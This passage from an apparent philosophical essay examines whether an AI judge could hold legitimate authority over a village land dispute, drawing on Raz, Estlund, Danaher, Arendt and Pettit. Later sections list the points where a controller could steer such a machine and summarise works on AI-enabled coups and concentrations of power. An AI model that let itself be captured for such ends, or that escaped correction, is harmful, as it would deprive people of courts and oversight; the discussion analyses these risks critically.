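The village land fits this model well in some respects. The descendants and the occupants already have reasons to give back what is not theirs, to avoid making families homeless and to keep the peace. Both sides are biased and neither has read all the deeds. If the machine has read them and weighs only those reasons, an occupant will probably treat the descendants more justly by following its ruling than by relying on his own sense of fairness. Dependence would also forbid the machine to favour the cheapest settlement for the state merely because the state is paying.

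But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, authority of this kind covers only people who would do better by obeying, and only on the matters where they would. A local historian who knows the archive better than the machine might have no duty to accept its findings, at least until her neighbours need a common boundary to work with. The independence condition also excludes matters that people should decide for themselves, even if someone else would decide better. The encyclopedia gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man towards better friendships than he would choose for himself. Whether a descendant forgives the state seems to be a choice of that sort. Raz's theory could therefore support the machine's authority over ownership and compensation, but it gives little support to a machine that declares the matter emotionally settled for the descendants.

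In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022), like Volokh, compares the machine with the judges it would replace. He adds that we may even have an obligation to adopt a machine that does better. His main example is bail, where a program predicts whether defendants will fail to appear or be arrested again. "Better" has a fairly clear meaning there because we can later check whether released defendants turned up. No later event would show whether the orchards should have gone to the descendants. Winter also addresses states that already have authority over their courts, so his argument may help them choose a tool but does not explain where their authority comes from.

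The American philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that the normal justification thesis gives authority to the wrong people. A financial adviser may know so much that her client would always do better by following her instructions. He would be foolish to ignore her, but he is not accountable to her for doing so, and she has no standing to demand that he obey. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, reports that Raz accepts part of this objection. An expert's opinion is not enough to establish authority on its own, but expertise can support authority when combined with other considerations, such as the need to coordinate or to fix a boundary that existing reasons leave vague.

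A land dispute involves both of those needs, so Darwall's example is a weaker objection there than in investment. Raz's answer still creates a problem for the machine's defenders, because a ruling can coordinate people only if most of them will follow it. A moderately good land court that everyone obeys may therefore have real authority, even if an unused machine would judge perfectly. On this view, better judgement supports authority only if people will also follow the judge.

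Coordination alone does not justify authority either. Peter describes a flight attendant who panics during an evacuation and yells random instructions that happen to get everyone out. Peter denies that this is legitimate authority, because a legitimate authority must be able to identify the right reasons or defer to someone who can. A Judge.AI that decided every case by flipping a coin, as Kieffaber suggests it could, would fail Peter's test, though a coin may be good enough where all that matters is that everyone does the same thing.

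A more disturbing example comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so incompetent that he will slow production. He acts better on his own reasons by obeying his supervisors than by refusing, which seems to give the Nazis authority over him. One proposed repair requires an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. If that is right, accurate directives are not enough to give a machine authority, and it matters whether the machine, or someone behind it, can take responsibility for a ruling.

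Raz's theory also includes a condition about knowledge, which Placani describes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) as a requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. She thinks this condition causes trouble for the theory. It is also a problem for an opaque machine, because even if every ruling were correct, villagers who had no way to tell would not be justified in treating the rulings as binding. An audit of old cases with known answers might give them good grounds for trusting the machine's fact-finding, but it is harder to see what would count as a known answer about whether thirty years of occupation should defeat an old title.

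### Knowing best and being the boss

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that better judgement does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. But he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that those people should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We let doctors treat us because they are experts, but their right to operate comes mainly from our consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so experts would need some other principle to justify ruling them.

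Estlund's own principle is that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which can include mistaken ones. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, he argues, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine. Some views are disqualified, though he does not give a full list. One is the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others. Objections that depend on disqualified views carry no moral weight. The principle concerns the objections a reasonable person could have, not whether anyone has actually agreed, so it does not give each person a veto. In Cato Unbound (2006) he adds that even if he has no doubts about who the experts are, it is enough that some reasonable citizens could.

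A villager might accept that the machine has read every deed correctly and still reject its conclusion that present housing needs outweigh ancestral claims. Another might distrust the machine because the state that took the land also kept the archive. Neither has to be crazy or vicious to object, so on Estlund's principle the machine's better judgement would not justify forcing its ruling on them.

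The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he replied that "because I know best", when it is true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. The suspicion has some force, because the result depends heavily on which views are disqualified, and a theorist could disqualify views until only democrats were left. Caplan's comparison is less fair, because Estlund does not rest democracy on numbers alone. An equal vote also has the advantage that people can accept it without agreeing that somebody else is wiser than they are.

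Estlund also thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were all that counted, he says, a coin flip would do as well as an election. A jury's verdict has moral force even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not release a convict merely because he privately believes the convict is innocent. The verdict has this force partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at convicting only the guilty. Estlund thinks a decision procedure should be the most accurate of those that are generally acceptable, which may not be the most accurate of all. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) similarly argues against Raz that the soundness of outcomes cannot completely explain democratic authority.

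*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable, concludes that his principle does not defeat every argument for such rule. It offers a more modest reason to resist, that the choice of procedure may change the options available. In the village, neighbours who negotiate could decide to share the harvest for ten years while the occupants build elsewhere. A judge who can only declare an owner cannot reach that result, however accurate the judge is. This objection holds even if the machine never errs, although its designers could meet the objection by giving the machine wider powers.

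Peter takes a position between Raz and Estlund. She thinks expertise can ground authority, because people can hold themselves accountable to truths about what they have reason to do. But political questions are often too complex for anyone to have sufficiently robust expertise, and others can then validly contest a claim to know best. In those cases, authority has to rest on relationships in which people answer to one another.

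Peter and Estlund differ more sharply if the machine never errs. For Peter, a machine whose expertise was firmly established would remove much of the reason for looking elsewhere. Estlund's objection holds even if the machine is right, as long as reasonable people can doubt that it is. It would weaken only if the machine's reliability became so obvious that doubting it was unreasonable. That could happen with questions of fact, as it more or less has with DNA tests of paternity. But people could go on doubting the machine's answers in good faith for a very long time on a question like how much weight to give an ancestor's grave.

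### Opacity and the justification of algorithmic power

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms organise and constrain public decisions. He argues that algocracy has the same fault as rule by experts. Its defenders point to better results, but they ask the public to submit to a process whose reasoning it cannot follow or take part in. He separates this worry about opacity from worries about the hidden collection of personal data, which a privacy law might fix. He is pessimistic about remedies for opacity because people are unlikely to give up systems that work well, and human reviewers may not understand the systems they are meant to check.

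A machine may rely on patterns that no human expert recognises as reasons. Human experts are opaque too, since few patients could follow a surgeon's reasoning and no one can inspect a judge's brain, but other surgeons can question a surgeon in terms they share. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, divides opacity into complexity, which makes a system hard for anyone to understand, and secrecy, which companies protect as intellectual property. Legislators can end secrecy. For complexity, Abiri suggests substitutes such as stable published principles, plain-language letters giving reasons and a way to have a decision reviewed. He is writing about perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people recognise power as rightful, so his remedies might make rulings more acceptable without giving the machine a right to make them.

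Danaher's objection applies even when a machine's rulings are correct, because a correct ruling can still be incomprehensible. If a future machine could explain its rulings in terms that ordinary people could check, most of the objection would disappear, but Estlund's question about who made it boss would remain.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that many researchers propose statistical tests of fairness for automated decision systems without asking whether anyone was entitled to use those systems on people. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who asks whether power is exercised by the appropriate person, in the correct way and for the right ends. Lazar argues that power needs all three kinds of justification because it threatens the freedom of the people under it, their equality with whoever holds it and their ability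 to govern themselves collectively. A machine that never erred might serve excellent ends and follow its procedure perfectly, but its accuracy would not show that the appropriate person was in charge.

Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. According to Abiri, Lazar thinks that those who design and deploy these systems owe the public an explanation sufficient for a reasonable person to determine that the power they are subject to is legitimate. A true explanation can still fall short of this. If one farmer is told which documents affected his case, that may help him appeal, but the village still would not know who chose the rule on long occupation or what entitled them to choose it.

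Lazar's account allows some algorithmic power to be justified, and Stone and Mittelstadt likewise think that the kind of authorisation needed depends on the power. A company that may lawfully set insurance premiums does not necessarily need new permission to calculate them with software. New authorisation is needed when automation changes who decides or what they can do. Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending, which gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. On this view, a court could probably use a program to add up damages under its existing powers, but letting the program choose the standard would make it a new ruler in need of its own authorisation.

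### Whether the judge must be human

Some objections concern the judge's nature more than its authorisation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a defence of human judges that will still hold once machines are more accurate. They propose that in a democracy, those who judge should also be able to be judged. A juror knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and this makes the verdict something like self-government among equals. A machine has no liberty to lose, so they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

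The argument is about equality, so it applies even to a machine that never errs. How much it proves is unclear, because a citizen judge who orders a deportation will never face deportation, and a rich judge is unlikely to be tried for stealing bread. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that being broadly liable to the same law is enough, or that these cases are defects in human courts too. But in some disputes people want an outsider as judge. The villagers might prefer a foreign arbitrator because she owns no land in the country and will never live under her own ruling. Role reversal seems most persuasive for criminal juries, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson emphasise, and much less so for arbitration.

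In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines several grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none of them justifies it. One is that human decisions would be more accurate across the population, which is often false. Another is that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, but many human procedures offer little of either, and designers can build both into an automated one. He also considers the complaint that machines treat people as members of groups and not as individuals, and the harms that automated decisions may do to others. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that, for example, about 30 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% go on to do what it predicts.

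Huq makes a strong case against treating human involvement as valuable in itself. A tired official who approves whatever appears on the screen adds little to anyone's dignity. But the right he proposes instead fits bail and welfare fraud better than the village land case, because it depends on calibration, which requires an event to predict. He also asks what an individual may demand from a state that already has the right to decide, so one could agree with him completely and still think that a machine has no authority until a legitimate body grants it.

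### The right answer for the wrong reason

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) aims his objection at a machine with perfect accuracy. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and can therefore predict, word for word, what any human judge will write. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that makes the same predictions from patterns in existing texts. Suppose one of them replaces a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If the Martian answers honestly, it will say that the particles were arranged so that a human judge's printer would have produced that order. The monster's honest answer will be about how often certain words follow others. Neither answer is even an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay.

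Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that data-driven artificial intelligence is in the monster's position, because it bases its outputs on correlations. This is a defect in a legal ruling, because the ruling's validity depends on the reasons behind it. He doesn't require those reasons to be good ones, and "there is a rule that says so" would be enough. The defect would not matter in an economic forecast, which can properly rest on correlations, or in a newspaper, which could print the monster's version of a critic's review without needing to know its basis.

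Volokh's persuasion test seems to avoid the problem, since a program that passes it can write an opinion with excellent reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such an opinion justifies the result afterwards and was not the basis for reaching it. Many cases have several defensible results, and one of them is right partly because a proper process chose it. If human judges reviewed each case afresh to supply the missing reasons, the machine would be redundant. Arbitrus is an example of justification after the fact, because its classifiers pick the winner before its language models write the explanation.

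The most familiar reply is that human judges may not know their real reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that this would discredit human courts without justifying machine judges. He also argues that a judge's conscious reasoning is not the same thing as the activity of her neurons, so a physical explanation of her decision does not show that she had no reasons. He finds juries a harder case, since they give no reasons and their members may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that the objection may not apply to juries because they decide questions of fact, but admits that this could let a machine replace a jury. On his argument, a machine might properly find out what the villagers' deeds covered, but it could not validly decide what follows from them.

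His distinction between having reasons and writing them down is valuable, but his claim about all present and future systems is much less secure. He holds that artificial intelligence only predicts what people would do or regard as correct. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself without records of human games, and its best moves were not predictions of what a person would play. This shows that "predicting humans" is too narrow a description, though not that the program had reasons in his sense. He also allows that a person's conscious reasoning can be more than the neural activity beneath it, but denies that anything similar could be true of computation. Philosophers disagree about both claims. As he intended, his objection applies even to a perfectly accurate machine, but only if he is right about how the machine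 works.

### Consent as a way out

A valid agreement, the kind Arbitrus relies on, avoids most of these difficulties. People who consent, like people who promise, use their control over their own rights to take on a duty. An arbitrator's award can then bind them even if it is mistaken, and so could a machine's. The machine's errors matter mainly in judging whether they were sensible to choose it.

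An agreement authorises only what its terms cover, and Locke held that nobody can consent to a power to destroy or enslave them. People must also know that they are consenting. Locke thought that enjoying the benefits of a state could count as agreement, but Estlund objects that a person could then consent without realising it, which defeats the purpose of asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for silent consent: everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and refusing must not bring too much harm. A board member who stays silent when the chair asks for objections may meet these conditions, but a customer who keeps using a website after its owner adds an arbitration clause to page 40 of the terms probably does not.

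Of these conditions, the one about the harm of refusing is the hardest to apply. David Hume compared people who remain in their native country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while he slept. The man's staying aboard is not consent to the captain's command, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. But a terrible alternative does not always cancel an agreement. Soldiers who promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives seem to be bound by that promise, and people with a serious illness can make valid contracts for treatment. A man who threatens to kill you unless you lend him your car, however, gains no right to drive it. The difference may be who made the alternative so bad.

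The villagers' agreement is mixed in this way. The descendants accepted the machine because the seizure had given them reason to distrust the state's courts, so the state is badly placed to hold them to that choice as if it had been free. The occupants did not seize the land, and they might fairly say that the descendants promised them they would accept the result. The agreement could therefore bind the descendants more firmly towards the occupants than towards the state. Stone and Mittelstadt find that consent often fails for automated decisions generally, because the systems are opaque and people have little choice about facing them.

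The families' agreement also cannot bind third parties, because people can sign away only their own rights. The descendants in the village cannot surrender the claim of a cousin abroad. Ownership makes the problem worse because it is a right against everybody. A contract between two families can oblige each to stay off the other's field, but it cannot oblige a passing shepherd to do so. To bind him, the machine's award needs the backing of a public system of property law, and that system needs a source of authority other than the families' agreement.

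The present villagers also cannot consent for the unborn. Locke wrote that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, but may attach conditions to his land that a son accepts if he chooses to inherit it. By this reasoning, an occupant's daughter who inherits an orchard under the machine's award accepts the award's limits in return for the land, while a descendant's daughter whose parents lost the case inherits nothing and has so far agreed to nothing.

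Many philosophers deny that authority always needs consent, since it may seem absurd that anyone could escape a perfectly just ruling by refusing to consent to it. Some hold that a state may rule when its rule is necessary for urgent moral ends such as justice or peace. Simmons replies with the case of a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs it well. Most people feel that good government does not make the annexation rightful, though defenders of the theory answer that real annexations involve violence and injustice, which may explain the feeling.

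Estlund suggests another argument that could support the authority of an infallible machine. Everyone accepts that consent can be void, as when it is given at gunpoint, and he asks why refusal should never be void too. If a passenger would be wrong to refuse a competent flight attendant's instructions after a crash, perhaps she is bound by them even if she refuses. Similarly, a villager might be wrong to reject a machine that never erred, and her refusal might not count. That conclusion would require the machine to be as necessary to the village as the flight attendant is to the evacuation. If a human court could hear the machine's findings, check what it was able to and make the final ruling, the villager could reject the machine as final judge without denying her neighbours justice.

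## Political theory on who answers for the machine and who controls it

Suppose the villagers' agreement holds and the machine has a right to decide who owns the land. An occupant who loses his orchard may still want somebody to explain the ruling, and to compensate him if it was wrong. He may also want to know who can alter the machine before his neighbour's case comes up. These concerns conflict, because it seems unfair to make people answer for a machine they cannot control, but anyone with enough control to answer for its rulings can probably steer them too.

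### Which parts of accountability fail

Accountability once ran from subjects to their ruler. Bovens traces the idea to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Today we expect authorities to answer to citizens. If a machine could examine everyone's papers and no one could question it, the arrangement would be closer to William's than to ours.

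Bovens's modern definition of accountability requires explanation, questioning by a forum and possible consequences. A machine can do some of this better than a judge, because it can explain a ruling at any length and answer follow-up questions at any hour. But the explanation has to be about the actor's own conduct, and written reasons like those of Arbitrus may not describe what produced the ruling.

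Making a machine face consequences is harder still. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism. He also counts the damage that bad publicity did to her career as a consequence. Engineers can retrain or delete a model, which may prevent its next mistake, but we can't safely assume that fear of deletion keeps a model honest. Bovens also includes a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, but no forum would have that power if the machine's judgment were final.

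Human judges also face fairly light consequences for bad rulings. American courts have protected them from damages claims even over malicious rulings. But a judge can still lose her colleagues' respect or her post, and she can go to prison for taking bribes.

Accountability matters even when there are no errors to find. An honest treasurer still has to show the club her books, and the members may simply approve them. If the machine never erred, the forum it answers to would approve every ruling, but outsiders would have good reason to trust its record only if someone had been able to examine it.

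### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns their house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Matthias argues that machines that learn fit neither description. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The failure may not even be a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be justly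 held responsible. The executive also cannot work out whom to blame from a statistic such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance.

Suppose the machine is a judge instead of a lift, and it jails an innocent man. The developers did not foresee it, the court ran the system as the manual required, and the clerk entered the right facts, so everyone has an honest excuse.

The excuses seem weaker for a machine that judges cases than for one that runs a lift, though. A minister who makes a machine's rulings final, knowing that about one in a hundred will be wrong, cannot predict which defendants will suffer. But she has accepted that some will, and she has denied them an appeal. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers, although he treats this as a separate point. Many current language models also do not learn while in use.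 Their developers change them through updates, which returns some control to identifiable people.

A gap in blame remains for the particular ruling. We can blame the minister for a reckless policy, but nobody convicted this man carelessly, as a lazy judge might have. A machine that never erred would close the gap, because there would be no wrongful convictions to blame anyone for.

### Rule by nobody

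The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt objected to bureaucracy on grounds that apply even when its decisions are correct. In *Reflections on Violence*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, Arendt (1969) called bureaucracy "the rule by Nobody", under which citizens have nobody left to argue with, bring grievances to or put pressure on. They are still governed, and since everyone is equally powerless, she called it "a tyranny without a tyrant". In her book *On Violence*, quoted in First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody*, she wrote that it becomes impossible "to localize responsibility and to identify the enemy". On her account, people lose the power to act, and an efficient office could take that away as thoroughly as an incompetent one.

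Arendt also thought that the more bureaucratic public life becomes, the more attractive violence will be. If she was right, DavidCooper's machine for ending wars might give the losing side a new reason to fight. Her evidence was the student revolts of the 1960s, which she read as rebellions against bureaucracy in both East and West, though they can be read in other ways.

The comparison between bureaucracies and machine judges is also imperfect. A bureaucracy wears people out by sending them from desk to desk, while a machine judge could hear everybody at once. But a villager gains little from a patient hearing after the ruling if nothing she says can change it. It may also be wrong to say that "Nobody" rules her, since somebody owns the machine and can alter it.

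### When the judge no longer exists

*What is it like to be a Judge* raises what it calls the versioning problem. A company may retrain or replace the model that decided a case before anyone hears the appeal, whereas a human judge remains the same person. The paper compares the judge to a feoffee to uses, a landholder in old English law who held property for someone else's benefit. The Court of Chancery held him personally answerable because its law "fastened upon conscience, not office". A model that no longer exists has no conscience for the law to act on, and the paper doubts that the model had one even when it decided the case.

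This is not a very strong argument about appeals. An appeal goes ahead even if the human judge who made the ruling has retired or died, because the higher court reviews the ruling and the record. Machines even have an advantage, because an auditor can rerun the case if the court keeps the exact model, its instructions and the evidence it received, which is impossible with a judge's mind. A law on record-keeping would therefore solve much of the practical problem, but there would still be nobody to punish, which is the concern behind the comparison with Chancery.

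Replacing the model causes a bigger problem for rulings given in advance. Kieffaber promises that Judge.AI will not change its answer between a citizen's question and her prosecution. Suppose a villager asks in spring whether she may plough a strip of land, the machine rules that she may, and the developer replaces the model in summer. If the new model applies the law differently, either the promise fails or the new model has to follow the old model's answers, which would bring back something like the case law that Kieffaber wanted to abolish.

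The change can also be unintended. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat reports a speaker's warning about "model drift", in which a model starts to behave in ways its designers did not intend. Versions that never erred would agree wherever the law settled the question, but could still disagree where it did not. In those cases, Kieffaber would let the machine flip a coin.

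### Naming somebody

Legislators could decide in advance who answers for the machine. Employers often have to pay for their employees' carelessness, even if they weren't careless themselves. A statute could similarly make a named deployer, perhaps the minister of justice, responsible for the machine. She would have to preserve every version of the model, publish its error rates, compensate people wronged by its judgments and answer questions in parliament.

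This reply resolves much of the difficulty. Matthias's executive would know whom to sue, and Arendt's protesters would have a minister to confront. It does less to provide explanations, because the minister could say why she chose the system without knowing why it took one family's orchard. If rulings are final, she can compensate the family but cannot return the orchard. Naming a responsible office does not guarantee prompt answers either. Ministers and a department were in charge of Australia's Robodebt scheme throughout, yet it unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients for years.

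A deployer who must answer for the machine's rulings will also want power over them. A minister who could lose her job over a bad ruling will ask for a way to prevent bad rulings, and she may use it to prevent embarrassing ones as well. Making deployers more accountable in this way therefore makes their control over the machine a greater concern.

### A million cases

A machine whose rulings are final can make fewer mistakes than human judges overall and still fail one group badly. In an invented example, a country's courts decide a million cases a year, one per person. Human judges get 5% of them wrong, and appeals correct half of those mistakes. The machine gets 1% wrong, but all 10,000 mistakes fall on one group of 20,000 people, so half the group is wrongly judged and cannot appeal.

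The group might be families who hold land by custom and have never had deeds. The machine treats a missing deed as proof that there is no title, so it rules against all 20,000 of them, though half owned their land. The table is based on the assumption that human mistakes and corrections are spread evenly over the population.

| | Human courts with appeals | Final machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings at first | 50,000 | 10,000 |
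| Corrected on appeal | 25,000 | 0 |
| Still wrong | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Still wrong, within the group of 20,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Still wrong, among the other 980,000 people | 24,500 | 0 |

The machine wrongs 15,000 fewer people than the courts do, but it wrongs half of one group. Each of those families sees only its own loss and knows that the machine is right 99% of the time, so the family may well conclude that its case was weak. Because there are no appeals, no lawyer argues a series of similar cases and no higher court notices that they all went wrong in the same way.

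Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that people can live under biased automated decisions without realising it. She also describes a case in which review worked. A woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities had her public medical funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. When she challenged the decision, a federal court found that the contractor had disclosed nothing about what went into the algorithm. If the contractor's figure had been final, the secrecy would probably have continued.

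The example shows that a lower average error rate is not enough to decide whether to abolish appeals. Its numbers are made up, so it cannot show that a real machine's mistakes would cluster like this. Human mistakes cluster too, and people who are poor or unpopular may be the least able to appeal. Clustered mistakes are also easier to put right once somebody finds them, since one correction to the machine could resolve all 10,000 cases.

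Appeals can also do harm. Suppose every loser appeals against the machine, and human reviewers correct half of its 10,000 mistakes but wrongly reverse 1% of its 990,000 correct rulings. They remove 5,000 errors and add 9,900, which leaves 14,900 people wronged instead of 10,000. If the machine is much better than its reviewers, ordinary appeals could make things worse, and this is probably the best argument for finality. It is not an argument against examining the rulings for patterns. The example would not apply to a machine that never erred.

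### Where a controller can steer

The machine's controller has several ways to affect what happens in the village.

| Point of control | What the controller can do | What it might look like in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Choose what developers train the system to achieve | Reward quick settlements, which favour whoever is on the land |
| Training data | Choose the records and past rulings it learns from | Leave out oral testimony about old boundaries |
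| Instructions | Write the standing directions it follows in every case | Tell it to treat thirty years' occupation as ownership |
| Updates | Replace the model, or choose when to | Install a new version a week before the state's own case |
| Choice of cases | Decide which disputes reach it | Send it claims against the occupants but none against officials |
| Enforcement | Decide which rulings to carry out | Evict the occupants at once and delay the compensation |
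| Off switch | Suspend its work or end it | Shut it down before it rules on the seizure |

A controller would keep several of these powers even if the machine never erred. He can still get what he wants by picking the cases, enforcing only some rulings or switching the machine off. He can also use instructions that set the standard, because the machine would then apply his rule correctly. But tampering with the training data by leaving out evidence about boundaries helps him only if the machine then gets some boundaries wrong.

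Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, thinks it is close to impossible to separate a court's administrative uses of algorithms from its decisions. For example, the seemingly administrative choice to hold a hearing remotely may change how a judge reacts to an argument. She infers this from studies of teaching and meetings, so the effect on verdicts remains a reasonable guess.

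Kieffaber doubts that anyone could rig a language model. He relies on an opinion by the American judge Kevin Newsom, who thought it almost inconceivable that someone could secretly add enough text to sway a model trained on more than 400 billion words. This offers some reassurance about outsiders, but the people who run a model can sway it without altering the training text, by changing a few lines of its instructions, as an episode with xAI's chatbot Grok showed in 2025.

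Kieffaber's main defence is the stipulation in his hypothetical that Judge.AI is "a perfectly neutral arbiter". But someone could still alter a machine that rules neutrally now so that it rules differently later. Kieffaber could stipulate that nobody can alter it, but he also wants citizens who dislike its readings to be able to have the legislature "patch" the algorithm, which would give whoever installs the patch control over the machine.

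Kieffaber also quotes James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, who wrote that government would need no controls if angels governed men. He takes this to mean that a judge without human failings needs fewer checks. In his republic, though, ordinary people, who have those failings, maintain the machine.

### Judging one's own cause

Under an old rule of law, nobody may judge their own case. The rule disqualifies anyone with a stake in the result, however honest or competent they are. If a state that seized a village's land also runs the machine that rules on the seizure, it is partly judging itself. A private developer would be in the same position if a villager sued it over a faulty ruling and its machine decided the suit.

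The rule against judging one's own case would still apply to whoever controls the machine, even if the machine has no interests of its own. In a human court, a judge with an interest in the case can step aside for a colleague. No other judge could replace Judge.AI, because much of its appeal lies in being a single judge for the whole country.

The separation of powers applies the same caution to government as a whole by having different bodies make, apply and enforce the law. Kieffaber accepts that Judge.AI would merge the court with the legislature, but replies that a statute is already the legislature's program for judges, and that the legislature would have roughly as much power as if all judges read statutes in the same way. This is a fair answer about reading statutes, but courts in many countries also protect people from the legislature.

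Katyal traces the American version of this protection to a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case, *Carolene Products*. Courts would normally defer to the legislature on economic regulation, but would look more closely at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", whom ordinary politics may fail to protect. A machine that applied such a law without error would still carry out the majority's hostility. The standard it applied could include a check on the legislature, but then someone other than the legislature would have to control that standard.

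Winter thinks judicial independence could fade without anyone planning it. Machine judges would have less democratic legitimacy than human ones, so legislatures would feel justified in writing more specific laws that left the machines little discretion. Voters would then blame the legislature for unpopular verdicts, and even a government that believed in independent courts might give in to the pressure and take more control over them.

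Winter discusses the argument of another legal scholar, Michaels, who fears that the legal profession would shrink until nobody was left to notice abuses. Winter is less worried, because the public might pay more attention to how laws are made. Both views are predictions about politics, and a country with a strong constitution might prove them wrong.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why a power can be objectionable even if nobody uses it. In the theory, as described in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, and will probably arrange his life to keep the master kind. Interference is not always domination, however. For example, an alcoholic may be grateful to someone who locks the drinks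 cupboard.

Suppose a company runs the village's machine for twenty years and never changes a ruling, though the villagers know it could. A farmer with a boundary dispute coming up may decide not to criticise the company in the newspaper, in which case the company has influenced him without doing anything. On Pettit's view, the farmer is dominated even if every ruling is correct, because the company could have changed any of them.

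Hamilton also reports an opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and does not get hungry or proud. But they add conditions. If a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, for example, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that the algorithm does not merely transmit its creators' will. Their argument shows that the algorithm itself may not dominate people, but it leaves open whether those who control it do.

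Hamilton cites the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who reject Pettit's starting point and defend the older idea that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view the village should ask how likely the company is to interfere, and a company with a reputation to protect may be very unlikely to. But the village cannot fix that likelihood in advance, since the company may be sold or a new government may pressure it. Pettit requires that people have enough power over the controller to stop it acting with impunity. He does not require the village to do without a controller, which would be impossible if the machine ever needed repair.

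### Seizures of power

Whoever controls the machine might also seek power beyond the disputes it judges. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, and warns that automated forces could make coups more likely. One reason, given in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), is that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, while a small group with very advanced AI systems might not need them. The same paper describes how power could pass to an AI company without a conspiracy, if a government comes to depend on the company's advanced AI for critical work.

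The reasoning in these works also applies to courts, though courts are not their main subject. People who seize power want officials to treat their orders as lawful, and human judges can refuse, delay or resign. If the judge is a machine, the plotters might only need to update it. The route through dependence resembles the Arbitration State that the makers of Arbitrus look forward to, in which private arbitration gradually takes over the work of public courts.

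*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe and that wide access to powerful systems is not automatically safe. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. The second is easier than usual to explain for a final machine judge, because courts are one of those means, and whoever captured the machine would also control where people take their complaints. Accuracy would not prevent this, since the paper notes that the problem can arise when the technology behaves as its operators intend.

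### Human courts also concentrate power

A defender of machine judges can fairly say that all this compares the machine with an ideal court. The nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court serve for life and can overrule an elected legislature on constitutional questions. Gentile describes critics who say that judges have turned the rule of law into "rule by judges" through broad interpretation. She also recalls the British newspaper headline that called High Court judges "Enemies of the people" after a ruling in 2016.

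Human courts have controllers too. Gentile describes how several governments have used judicial reforms to give the other branches more oversight of the courts, and cites Poland since 2015 as an example. Politicians choose judges in many countries and set the courts' budgets, and court officials may decide which judge hears which case. Most of the points of control in the table above therefore have an equivalent in human courts.

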